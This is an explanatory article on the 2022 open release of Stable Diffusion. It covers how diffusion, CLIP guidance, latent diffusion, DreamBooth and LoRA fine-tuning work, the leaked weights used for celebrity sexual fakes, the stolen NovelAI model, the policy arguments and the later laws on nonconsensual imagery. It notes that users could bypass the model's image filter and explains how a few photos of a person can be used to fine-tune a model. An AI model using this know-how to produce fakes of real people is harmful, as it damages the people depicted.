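# Open image generation models in 2022: Stable Diffusion's release and the first disputes over its safety

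## The open release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a typed description. Stability AI, a start-up in London, released it on 22 August 2022. Other companies already had such models, but OpenAI let people use the best known, DALL-E 2, only through a website. Stability AI gave away its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in a file small enough that anyone could run the model at home and alter it. Within days, people were arguing over whether the company should have published the file at all. By the end of November, hobbyists had retrained the model on pictures they chose, artists had objected to finding their work in its training data, and Stability AI had released version 2.0, whose training images it had filtered for sexual content.

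### Diffusion, and how text steers it

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, the developers add random noise to a real image in small steps until nothing recognisable remains. The network receives a noisy version x and the step number t, and predicts the added noise ε. *GLIDE*, an OpenAI paper (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), gives the training objective as the average of ‖ε − ε̂(x, t)‖², the squared error of the network's prediction ε̂. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats, often for a hundred steps or more.

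Nothing in this procedure involves words. The early free tools added them from outside with CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has two halves: f turns an image into a list of numbers and g does the same for a caption. Training raised the product f(x)·g(c) for images and captions that belong together and lowered it for the rest, so the product works as a score of how well a picture fits a text. A program can also compute how each pixel would have to change to raise that score. CLIP guidance adds this change to every denoising step:

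μ′ = μ + s · Σ · ∇(f(x) · g(c))

Here μ is the image the denoiser would have moved to by itself, Σ is the variance of the step, ∇ is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and s sets how strongly the image is pushed in that direction.

### Disco Diffusion

Hobbyists came across the method in free notebooks, which are programs that run on a remote computer and are used through a browser. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) credits Katherine Crowson with the idea of joining CLIP to an older image generator. Crowson also published a notebook that joined CLIP to a diffusion model. According to PYTTI-Tools' *A brief history of PyTTI*, other people's variants of Crowson's work multiplied during 2021. One was Disco Diffusion, whose first version dates from 29 October 2021. Its documentation calls it "a frankensteinian amalgamation" of other people's notebooks and credits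 more than a dozen contributors.

CLIP was trained on clean images, so it works poorly on half-denoised ones. The usual remedy, which *Composite Diffusion* (2023) describes, is to estimate the finished image at each step, score that estimate against the prompt, and use the score to correct the noisy image. This is slow because every step requires a run of the denoiser, a run of CLIP and a backward pass through both, and the original method used 1,000 steps. Daniel Russell, one of the contributors, cut the number to between 15 and 100. Another contributor added the option of scoring against several CLIP models at once, which improved accuracy but increased the computation in each step.

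The results could be striking but were often incoherent. The denoiser had been trained on photographs without captions, so the text influenced the image only through the nudges. Nichol and colleagues suspected that half-finished images were too unlike the images used to train the public CLIP models. They trained a CLIP model on noisy images, which worked better, and then had people compare pictures made with its guidance against others, two at a time. They converted the votes to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. CLIP guidance scored 29 for fit to the caption, against −106 for no guidance, but its gain in realism was slight, at −73 against −89. Nichol and colleagues guessed that the nudges produce pictures that raise CLIP's score without looking right to people.

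The clear winner of that test, at 111 for caption and 83 for realism, was classifier-free guidance, which needs no outside scorer. The developers train the denoiser on captioned images and leave the caption blank some of the time. When making a picture, the program computes two guesses at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε̂(blank) + s · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(blank))

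Stable Diffusion works this way, with s set to 7.5 unless the user changes it.

### Latent diffusion

The remaining problem was the amount of computation. Training the best diffusion models of 2021 took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and generating 50,000 samples took five days on a top-end chip. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that most of the data in a digital image encodes detail nobody notices, so a model that denoises pixels uses most of its computation on that detail.

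Stable Diffusion generates images in a compressed form. It uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that grid with little visible loss. The diffusion model learns to denoise this grid instead of the pixels. When the denoising is finished, a single pass through the decoder produces the image.

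A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 in total. Stable Diffusion's encoder shortens each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four values at every point, so the grid holds 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, 48 times fewer. The saving in time is smaller. Rombach and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 2.7 times in one comparison, which tested filling in missing parts of images with a compression factor of 4. They also tried factors from 1 to 32. Training was very slow with little or no compression, and at 32 the encoder discarded too much information to produce good images. Factors between 4 and 16 balanced training speed and image quality.

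Text enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Inside the denoiser, each point of the grid produces a query Q, which the network compares with a key K for each piece of text. The better the match, the more of that piece's value V flows into that point:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. A region that is turning into a cube can thus draw mostly on "red" and "cube" and little on "table". Stable Diffusion's text encoder is the text half of CLIP, which runs once before the denoising begins, where Disco Diffusion had to run CLIP at every step.

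On a standard test of captioned photographs, Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model nearly matched OpenAI's GLIDE with about a quarter of the parameters. It scored 12.63 against GLIDE's 12.24 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave the memory requirement as 6.9 gigabytes, which a gaming graphics card of the time could supply. The programmer Simon Willison estimated the file size at about 4.2 gigabytes, roughly that of a film on DVD.

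### Who built it, who paid, and what it learned from

Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the video-software company Runway, who both co-wrote the latent diffusion paper, led the work. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also credits EleutherAI, an open research group, and Crowson, by then Stability AI's lead developer for generative models. Stability AI supplied a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, backed the company with his private fortune, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. Mostaque argued for openness because he thought control of such models should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto", as he told a columnist for the Taipei Times (2022).

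The training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe collecting images with alt-text, the description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and dropped the poor matches, about 90 percent of some 50 billion pairs. Their detector marked 3 percent of the remainder as NSFW ("not safe for work", the usual label for nudity and sexual content). They tagged these images but kept them in the dataset so that each user could decide whether to use them.

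LAION also asked people to use the list only for academic research. Stability AI, which helped fund LAION, released a model trained on the list and allowed commercial use. The model's own documentation called the weights "research artifacts" and advised against putting them into products without further safeguards.

### The leak and the release

Stability AI gave the weights to researchers first, on 10 August, when more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day on the company's own servers. The researchers' terms forbade sharing the weights, but somebody did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that the model leaked on the message board 4chan before its public release and that users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. That entry relies on a single news report, but Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at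 MIT, also date the leak to a few days before the official release. By 24 August Reddit had banned several forums that were distributing such images, according to the OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022).

Rombach and colleagues, who built the model, had already warned in their December 2021 paper that cheaper image generation would make manipulated pictures easier to produce, and that deepfakes hurt women disproportionately.

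The public release followed on 22 August. The software included a filter that checked finished images. It was on by default, but users could adjust it. A week later, Willison (2022) listed in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* what people had already made from the model: a plug-in for Photoshop, a version for Apple laptops, and a way to turn a crude sketch into a detailed painting. DALL-E 2 had never given Willison that kind of control over composition. People didn't need Stability AI's permission to make any of these tools or the celebrity fakes.

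What stood between the two was a licence. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, published its text along with the code. It permits commercial use and lists forbidden ones, among them:

- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading false information in order to harm others
- defaming or harassing people
- discriminating on legally protected grounds
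- giving medical advice

The license's list of prohibited uses does not name pornography. The license prohibits a fake sexual image of a real person only if it counts as harassment, defamation or a breach of local law, and in 2022 only a few American states had made sharing such an image a crime.

The license's use restrictions would be difficult to enforce. Anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same restrictions, but the agreement is between the user and the licensors: Rombach, Esser and their fellow contributors. A woman whose face appears in a fake is not a party to it. The licensors reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how they could do so once the model is on somebody's own computer, and they would first have to learn of the misuse.

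### What OpenAI did with DALL-E 2

OpenAI, by contrast, had restricted access to DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues count ten controls on the system. Before launch, the company filtered offensive material from the training data, tested the model and brought in outsiders to attack it. It did not release the weights. Users had to register, explain what they wanted the model for and, until September, join a waitlist. OpenAI screened both prompts and finished images, suspended people who repeatedly tried forbidden requests, and kept patching gaps in its safeguards. Michigan Public (2022) reported that users could make 50 images a day during the research phase, though this limit was due to server load. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone using the system to produce particularly offensive images.

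Nearly all of these measures depend on the company running the model on its own machines. For example, a company cannot suspend users who run the model themselves, because they have no account.

OpenAI had also tried a cautious open release. In December 2021 it published a small version of GLIDE after removing pictures of people, and many violent images and hate symbols, from the training set. Nichol and colleagues tested this model in Crowson's notebook, where the public CLIP, trained on unfiltered data, brought back some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. CLIP did about as well with a diffusion model that was already public, so releasing the small GLIDE had added little risk. Still, the test showed that combining a filtered model with another public component could partly undo the filtering.

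### Export controls, or blame the user

On 22 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office. She called the release unsafe and urged the White House to use any powers it had, including export controls, comparing the technology to nuclear materials, which also have both good and terrible uses. She cited generated photographs of beaten Asian women in chat rooms and pornography on 4chan, some of it showing real people. She also quoted Mostaque telling users who wanted NSFW or offensive images to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released". Eshoo thought people had probably already made sexual images of minors, but acknowledged that nobody could know how many. The full letter is on Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' statements.

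The charge that Stability AI took "no discernable steps" against misuse is too strong, and Eshoo's own letter mentions the licence and the filter, though she was right that users could get round the filter. The weaker part of the letter is its proposed remedy, export controls, which govern what leaves a country. Much of the model's development had taken place in Munich and London, and by the date of the letter the file had been free to copy worldwide for a month. Eshoo did not explain how controls would help with this model, though they might have mattered for the next one.

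Ryan Khurana answered on 10 October in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, and so had a stake in the outcome. *The Moral Panic* argues on principle that every general-purpose tool has bad uses and that, unless its maker built it to do harm, the law should punish people who misuse it rather than restrict it in advance, just as nobody restricts Photoshop or the internet in advance. Khurana added that open models had ended the dominance of companies with large computing resources, and that the same technology could help detect fakes.

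Punishing a user requires identifying them. Khurana accepts that people can strip out the filtering and run the model on their own hardware, where no company keeps a record of who made what. Detecting a fake may get it taken down once it circulates, but does not identify the person who made it, and by then the victim's colleagues may have seen it.

### The argument from copying

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew criticized OpenAI as well as Stability AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also published elsewhere as *The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy*. They granted that OpenAI's safeguards worked. But OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and had published much of the method, and less than five months later there was a comparable model with no effective safeguards. They argued that if others can copy a system and release it openly, the original developer's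 precautions have failed, and that an honest risk assessment has to account for this possibility, which OpenAI's hardly mentioned.

From this they drew three requirements for developers: build the system for a narrow purpose that others cannot easily widen, limit access (including access to the details needed for replication), and publish a full account of harms and benefits. They judged that image generators failed the last requirement, because they saw no social benefit beyond entertainment to weigh against sexual fakes of real people. They were more worried that more dangerous AI systems might follow the same pattern.

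The core of Stable Diffusion was not copied from DALL-E 2. Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion in December 2021, four months before the DALL-E 2 paper. Stability AI did name DALL-E 2 among its influences, but Stable Diffusion owed more to CLIP, whose weights OpenAI had released openly. LAION used CLIP to filter its billions of images, and Stable Diffusion uses it to process prompts. This arguably strengthens the general point that open releases can have unforeseen uses, because a component that looked harmless in 2021 became part of another developer's image generator a year later, and keeping DALL-E 2 secret would not have prevented that.

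Readers of the forum objected. One asked whether a critic in the 1910s should have given up on film because it was mere entertainment and useful for propaganda. Another pointed out that society does not restrict cameras, though people use them for voyeurism. A third said that Photoshop can already produce pornographic fakes and counterfeit money, and that society regulates what people do with gene editing while welcoming the underlying technique. This commenter asked why society should not criminalize the creation of such fakes and leave the tool alone. The commenter who had brought up film also asked how the authors had measured the harm and what policy they were proposing, given that someone else would have built the tool anyway.

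The authors replied that they did not want a ban. They said film had obvious uses in education and communication, and doubted that image generators would ever be as useful. One commenter responded by suggesting better slides and scientific diagrams. The authors distinguished image generators from Photoshop by the effort required, since older methods took skill, time or many pictures of the victim, while new fine-tuning tools such as DreamBooth needed only three to five pictures. To the argument that the technology was inevitable, they answered that delay would give law and safety research time to catch up. As for regulating use, they supported stronger rights for victims to sue and to have images removed, but regarded these as remedies that come after the harm is done.

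The authors' best point is the difference in effort, which the comparison with cameras does not address. But that difference was not yet settled. One commenter who had spent a week with Stable Diffusion found that making realistic fakes was slow and probably easier in Photoshop, while the authors pointed to the new tools and how fast they were arriving. They had much less evidence about the amount of harm. Their figure of about 15,000 deepfakes online dated from 2019, before any of these models existed, and they did not estimate how long a delay would have lasted or what it would have achieved. They looked to the Federal Trade Commission for regulation but conceded that it mostly acts after the harm. In their leading example, it could act only because the company had broken its own promises. Their critics wanted laws against misuse but had no more to say than Khurana about how to catch a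 person working alone at home.

Some of the missing evidence became available in 2025, when researchers examined thousands of downloadable models on two sharing sites. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that 96 percent of the models built to imitate a particular real person imitated women, and that many showed signs that their makers intended them for nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. Because the researchers counted models, the number of victims remained unknown. Most of the models they counted were a type of file that did not exist when Stability AI published its weights and that users had to make themselves.

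## Fine-tuned and leaked models: Waifu Diffusion, NovelAI and DreamBooth

Mostaque estimated that training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on an A100 processor at about $4 an hour, or about $600,000 in total, in a question session on 10 October 2022 recorded in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. People could adapt the model without paying that much by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of new images. Within seven weeks of the release, a hobbyist had made Waifu Diffusion, a version for anime, and NovelAI was selling access to its own version, which had been stolen and put online. By then, DreamBooth, a method for teaching the model to draw a particular dog or person, could also run on a gaming graphics card.

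### Waifu Diffusion

Waifu Diffusion was a hobbyist's fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion ("waifu" is fan slang for a beloved anime character). Its developer, who went by the name of a video-game character, Reimu Hakurei, posted the files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hakurei's *waifu-diffusion* repository eventually listed eight contributors.

According to an early description of *waifu-diffusion*, Hakurei fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version released in August, on 56,000 pictures from Danbooru, a site where fans collect anime art. All the pictures had scored above 6 on an automatic measure of how attractive an image looks. The model went through the set four times. For *Waifu Diffusion v1.3*, the set grew to 680,000 images and the model went through it ten times, about thirty times as much training.

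Danbooru suited the purpose because its users label nearly everything in a picture, including hair colour, eye colour, garments, pose and expression. People wrote the alt-text in LAION-5B for other reasons, and a caption such as "girl in a park" leaves most of the picture undescribed. If captions seldom mention a green scarf, the model has little chance to learn which part of the image those words refer to. When every picture has a dozen tags, the tag for a green scarf appears alongside tags for different hair and blouses, so the model can learn to distinguish the scarf from the rest. People using the model can then write prompts with the same tags.

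### NovelAI's changes

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories, added an image generator on 3 October 2022. The generator was also a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Danbooru, whose operators publicly disowned the project. NovelAI's engineers had received Stable Diffusion for research before its public release. Within days of the generator's launch, NovelAI published an account of their changes to the model.

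One of NovelAI's changes was to use the output of the second-to-last layer of CLIP's text encoder, instead of the last layer as Stable Diffusion does. Google had done the same in its image generator, Imagen. OpenAI trained CLIP to reduce a caption to one short list of numbers for comparison with an image, and the values shift abruptly in the last layer to prepare for that. One of the test prompts was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", which names a singer character with turquoise hair. When the engineers used the last layer, the red of the dress tended to leak into her hair and eyes until late in training.

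NovelAI's engineers also stopped cropping every training image to a square. Square crops had led Stable Diffusion to draw people without heads or feet. They also made captions inaccurate, since an image of a king tagged "crown" might have the crown cropped out. Because all images in a training batch must be the same size, NovelAI sorted its images by shape into "buckets" and drew each batch from a single bucket. Bucket widths ranged from 256 to 1,024 pixels in steps of 64. For each width, NovelAI chose the greatest height, up to 1,024 pixels, that kept the area within 512 × 768 pixels, then repeated the procedure with width and height swapped. For most images, the remaining crop removed fewer than 32 pixels.

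NovelAI tripled the maximum prompt length, from 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 225. CLIP accepts only 75 tokens at a time, which a list of tags soon uses up, so NovelAI's program split longer prompts into pieces of 75, ran each through CLIP separately and joined the results. Cross-attention can easily use the longer input because each point of the image grid just has more keys to compare with its query.

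The last change was the addition of hypernetworks, small extra networks that alter the keys and values in cross-attention and leave the rest of the model untouched. A hypernetwork can steer the model towards a particular subject or style. NovelAI reported that hypernetworks sometimes matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning, especially with few training examples, where fine-tuning makes a model lose its general ability. It gave no figures for the comparison.

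### The breach and what came of the files

On 6 October, three days after the launch, someone stole and released NovelAI's source code and model. NovelAI was selling access to its model, whereas Stability AI had been about to give away the Stable Diffusion file that leaked in August.

Anlatan, the company that owns NovelAI, complained to the code-sharing site GitHub about repositories with links to its model, its development code and the backend software that ran the service. It wrote that it had now caught the same user twice. In November it complained to Google about a notebook that distributed the leaked weights. Users, meanwhile, tried to keep models available. In its Chinese community log, *新闻* ("News"), novelai.dev noted on 19 October that links to various models were going dead and asked readers with spare capacity to provide more. Four days later it relayed a report that a Chinese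 company, apparently Baidu, was blocking NovelAI's model.

It is hard to establish how many later anime models descend from the stolen file. Hobbyists commonly say that most of those built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 do, and the way they made new models lends this some weight. They often merged two existing ones by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

w = (1 − m) · w₁ + m · w₂

where m, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the second model. The merged file usually works, and it need not carry any record of its parents. Suspicion fell on Anything V3, a popular anime model, when a user posted Anlatan's complaint to Google under the heading *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"). Somebody replied that Anlatan had sent the model's uploader no such notice. The complaint itself was about the notebook, so it proves nothing about Anything V3's ancestry either way.

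NovelAI later released the weights of Anime V2, a newer model than the stolen one, for research and personal use. The company describes it as an old model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out two weeks after the theft. The weights carry both Stable Diffusion's licence, which lists forbidden uses, and a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use. NovelAI also published its code for sorting images by shape.

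### The quarrel over AUTOMATIC1111

The obvious program for running the stolen model was a free web interface by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* called it the leading community interface for Stable Diffusion. After the leak, the developer added support for hypernetworks, so the interface could work with NovelAI's files.

According to the novelai.dev log, Mostaque accused AUTOMATIC1111 of stealing code. The developer denied it, said the code was based on old, open research, and pointed out that the disputed function had been public since December 2021. The developer added that if anyone had copied, it was NovelAI, which had used code from the interface. Moderators of the Stable Diffusion Discord server then asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove hypernetwork support, because a core NovelAI developer was sure that the code was connected to the leak.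 AUTOMATIC1111 refused, and the moderators banned the developer.

Mostaque took responsibility for the ban on 10 October. He said Stability AI could not support stolen code or leaked models because of the legal and safety risks to its community. He acknowledged that NovelAI had copied code, but said it had withdrawn the code and apologised as soon as it heard, while AUTOMATIC1111 had done neither. He also said the copied code was under the AGPL, a licence that lets others reuse code if they publish their own. However, Latent Space lists the interface among projects that had no licence, in which case NovelAI had no permission to copy its code.

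Mostaque based his decision partly on messages he didn't make public, so outsiders could not check the charge of theft. AUTOMATIC1111 answered that charge but did not address the more awkward point that the new feature's immediate use was to run stolen files.

Mostaque offered to hear an appeal. On 13 October the interface disappeared from the pinned guide of Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum. None of this did the project much harm. The hypernetwork feature stayed, and since 11 October users had been able to train their own hypernetworks. GitHub still hosted the project, and Stability AI had not tried to have it removed. In late November developers were adapting it to run Stable Diffusion 2.0.

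### DreamBooth

Hakurei had used 56,000 pictures to teach the model a genre. In late August, a team at Google published *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which described a way to teach a model one particular object from three to five photographs.

To teach the model what a particular pet dog looks like, the owner captions every photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare word that serves as the dog's name. An ordinary word such as "special" works badly because the model must first unlearn its meaning. A random string tends to break up into single letters, which the model already associates with other things. Ruiz and colleagues therefore picked short, rare entries from the text encoder's vocabulary. They kept the word "dog" in the caption so that the model could draw on what it had learned about how dogs sit, run and look from behind.

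The untouched model also makes up to 1,000 pictures for the plain prompt "a dog". Training then minimises the average of

w · ‖x̂(αx + σε, c) − x‖² + λ · w′ · ‖x̂(α′x′ + σ′ε′, c′) − x′‖²

In the first term, x is a photograph of this dog, c is the encoded caption "a [V] dog", and ε is random noise. At a given step, α and σ set the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture, w is the weight of that step, and x̂ is the network's estimate of the clean picture. The second term repeats the calculation for x′, one of the model's own pictures, with c′, the encoded caption "a dog". The factor λ sets the weight of this second term, and Ruiz and colleagues used 1.

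Without the second term, the model gradually loses its ability to draw other dogs, because training has tied the word "dog" to this one. This fault is called language drift. The model's images also become less varied, repeating the poses and camera angles of the few photographs, especially if training runs long. The second term counters both faults by training the model to keep drawing dogs as it did before fine-tuning.

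According to the revised DreamBooth paper, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion with this method takes about 1,000 training steps, or five minutes on an A100. Ruiz and colleagues had people compare the results with those of Textual Inversion, which learns a new word and leaves the model unchanged. The judges found DreamBooth truer to the subject in 68 percent of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22 percent, and were undecided in the rest. The test set had thirty subjects, such as backpacks, sunglasses, dogs and cats. The same procedure works for a person, with "woman" or "man" in place of "dog".

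Google had built DreamBooth on Imagen, which it did not release, and this delayed outsiders by 12 days. Xavier Xiao, a researcher at Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rewrote the method for Stable Diffusion using Textual Inversion's public code. ecosyste.ms' *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion* dates his repository to 6 September. The first version needed more memory than most people's computers had. Over the next 25 days the requirement fell by 79 percent, with most of the work done by Xiao and Shivam Shrirao, an engineer in India, with help from Matteo Serva in Italy. By 8 October it had fallen to 8 gigabytes. This was little more than the model needed to run, so many people who could make pictures at home could now also train it on someone's photographs.

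Mostaque drew a further conclusion two days later: if something was missing from a model's training data, users could "train it back in".

### Models of real people

In August 2022, Reddit banned forums where people shared finished fakes. Fine-tuning let people share models for making them, and Civitai, a model-sharing site that opened that November, became the main place to do so. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured this.

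Most of what they counted were LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptation. A LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. It adds the product of two thin grids of numbers, B and A, to a grid of weights W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 768 × 768, it holds 589,824 numbers, while two thin grids of width 8 together hold 12,288. The file is therefore small, like a hypernetwork, and anyone with the base model can add it. Some uploaders said they had trained theirs on as few as 20 pictures of a person.

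Hawkins and colleagues first collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A few of the 2,804 uploader accounts had posted a large share of the models. One had posted 975, while about half had posted only one.

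The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. Flux is an open image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They discarded rarely used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| Base model | Models examined | Imitate a real person | Share of these depicting women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7.3%) | 95.4% |
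| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 97.0% |

The 96 percent figure for women comes from these 2,081 models of real people. It probably holds for the larger collection too, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women.

The evidence on sexual intent is less direct. About 12 percent of the labelled models that imitated a real person had names suggesting sexual content, usually because the person worked in pornography. In the larger collection, 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy" and well under 1 percent were tagged "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to state a model's purpose. A model that can make such images may also never have been used to make one. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons, and download counts do not show how people used the files.

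The totals could be too high or too low. They depend on uploaders' tags, and the same model may appear on both sites. They also leave out models that people kept to themselves or shared privately, and the hand-labelled sample missed any model whose name gave the person but not the base model.

Hugging Face's rules forbade content that depicted people without their consent, yet the researchers found almost 200 such models there. Civitai's looser rules covered only the pictures on display, so a model of a real woman could stay up as long as its sample images were decent. The researchers recommended closing this gap, asking uploaders for proof of consent and banning the most active accounts.

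Civitai went further in May 2025 and removed its models of real people. Some of the trade may then have moved elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked 4chan posts about sexual fakes and found a brief rise in mentions of models and other tools in July and August, though the two-month delay makes the link to Civitai's decision uncertain. Still, three quarters of the requests for tools on 4chan were for ones that let people make images themselves, so demand continued after the ban.

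### What the law reaches

The main American law on these images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal part took effect at once. It forbids "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to let people report such images, and to remove a reported image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to sites, apps and services that provide a forum for users' own content.

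The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces the platform duties. Shortly before the deadline, it sent reminders to large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). It also opened a website for complaints. Just after the deadline, it wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The possible penalty is up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). In the letters, the FTC faulted the sites for offering no way to request an image's removal, but added that it had not formally determined that they had broken the law.

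That complaint follows from what the Act covers, though it is an odd one to make to a site whose business is producing the images. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act criminalises distribution but not creation or possession. Someone who trains a LoRA on a colleague's holiday photographs and does not share the results does not break it. Some states do punish creation. Minnesota targets the tools, barring anyone who runs a website or software from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person. But its law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which may well describe Stable Diffusion with a home-made LoRA.

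In England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is itself an offence under a 2025 law, whether the image is real or synthetic. A 2026 law adds an offence covering tools intended for making such images. It presumably would not cover a general-purpose model, but it might cover a LoRA with an actress's name and the tag "porn".

Even if creating a fake is an offence, the police must still find people who work alone, a problem that neither Khurana nor his opponents solved. Mai and colleagues see some promise in watermarks, faint signals in a generated image that identify the model that made it. If the police find a watermarked fake on a seized computer, the mark could help show that the owner made the picture rather than downloaded it. Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning removes such marks, and the police would need some other reason to seize the computer.

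## Artists, training data and copyright

Many illustrators and photographers complained that Stable Diffusion's developers had copied their pictures for training without asking, that the model could reproduce particular pictures, and that anyone could type a living artist's name and get new pictures in that artist's style.

Copyright law treats these complaints differently. Downloading a picture to train on it makes a copy, which normally requires permission. In the United States a developer can plead fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. An output that closely matches a protected picture can also infringe copyright, and the parties may then dispute how often this happens and whether the developer or the user is responsible. Copyright does not cover style, so an illustrator who owns the rights to a painting of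 a dragon cannot use them to stop other people from painting dragons with the same lighting and brushwork.

### Greg Rutkowski and Hollie Mengert

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In September 2022, Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that his name appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion images. Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. Rutkowski usually added English alt text to the paintings he uploaded, which made them easy for LAION to collect. When he searched for his name, he found pictures he had not made, and he feared that within a year people would struggle to find his real work.

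An artist could lose commissions this way even if the model copies no particular painting. Someone who adds Rutkowski's name to a prompt usually gets a castle or a dragon that he never painted.

In late October a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, and published the model, named after her style, for anyone to use. The training took two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. The writer and programmer Andy Baio interviewed both the user and Mengert, who told him that it felt invasive to see her name on the tool. She also said that clients such as Disney owned some of the pictures, so she could not have given permission for those even if the user had asked.

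Mengert's case shows how poorly copyright addresses what artists minded most. She was upset by the use of her name and the imitation of her style, neither of which copyright covers. Copyright does cover the user's copying of her pictures, but for some of them the right to complain belonged to her clients.

### What the training set contained

At first artists could not easily find out whether Stability AI had used their work. Daring Fireball's *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images Used to Train* (2022) quotes Baio's complaint that image generators "feel like a black box". LAION had published its list of images, but it was too large for most people to download, let alone search. Baio and Willison therefore put a searchable sample online. It contained 12,096,835 images, according to Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*. This was about 0.5 percent of the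 2.3 billion images in the first stage of training and 2 percent of the 600 million in the later stages.

Baio found that 47 percent of the images in the sample came from only 100 domains. Pinterest, where people mostly repost other people's pictures, supplied over a million. Fine Art America, which sells prints, supplied about 698,000, and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, about 67,000. Thomas Kinkade, a painter of glowing cottages who died in 2012, had the most images of any artist, with 9,268. Only three of the 25 artists with the most images were still alive.

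These proportions may not hold for the full training set, because the sample contained only images that scored above 6 for attractiveness, which probably favoured paintings and professional photographs. The sample still showed that the training data included working artists' pictures. Some images came from Pinterest, so an artist who blocked scrapers from a personal website would not have kept out copies posted there.

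### Opt-outs and the ArtStation protest

In September 2022 Spawning, a small company whose founders included two musicians, opened a site called Have I Been Trained, where artists could search LAION-5B and mark pictures to exclude from future training. In December Stability AI agreed to drop the marked pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the opt-out register held about 80 million images, most of them added through agreements with large platforms rather than requests from individual artists.

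On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator that ran Stable Diffusion. It also offered members a "noai" tag, a line of web page code they could use to ask scrapers not to use the page's images for training. At first, DeviantArt added the tag only when a member requested it. Members were furious, and within about a day the site had switched it on for everyone's work.

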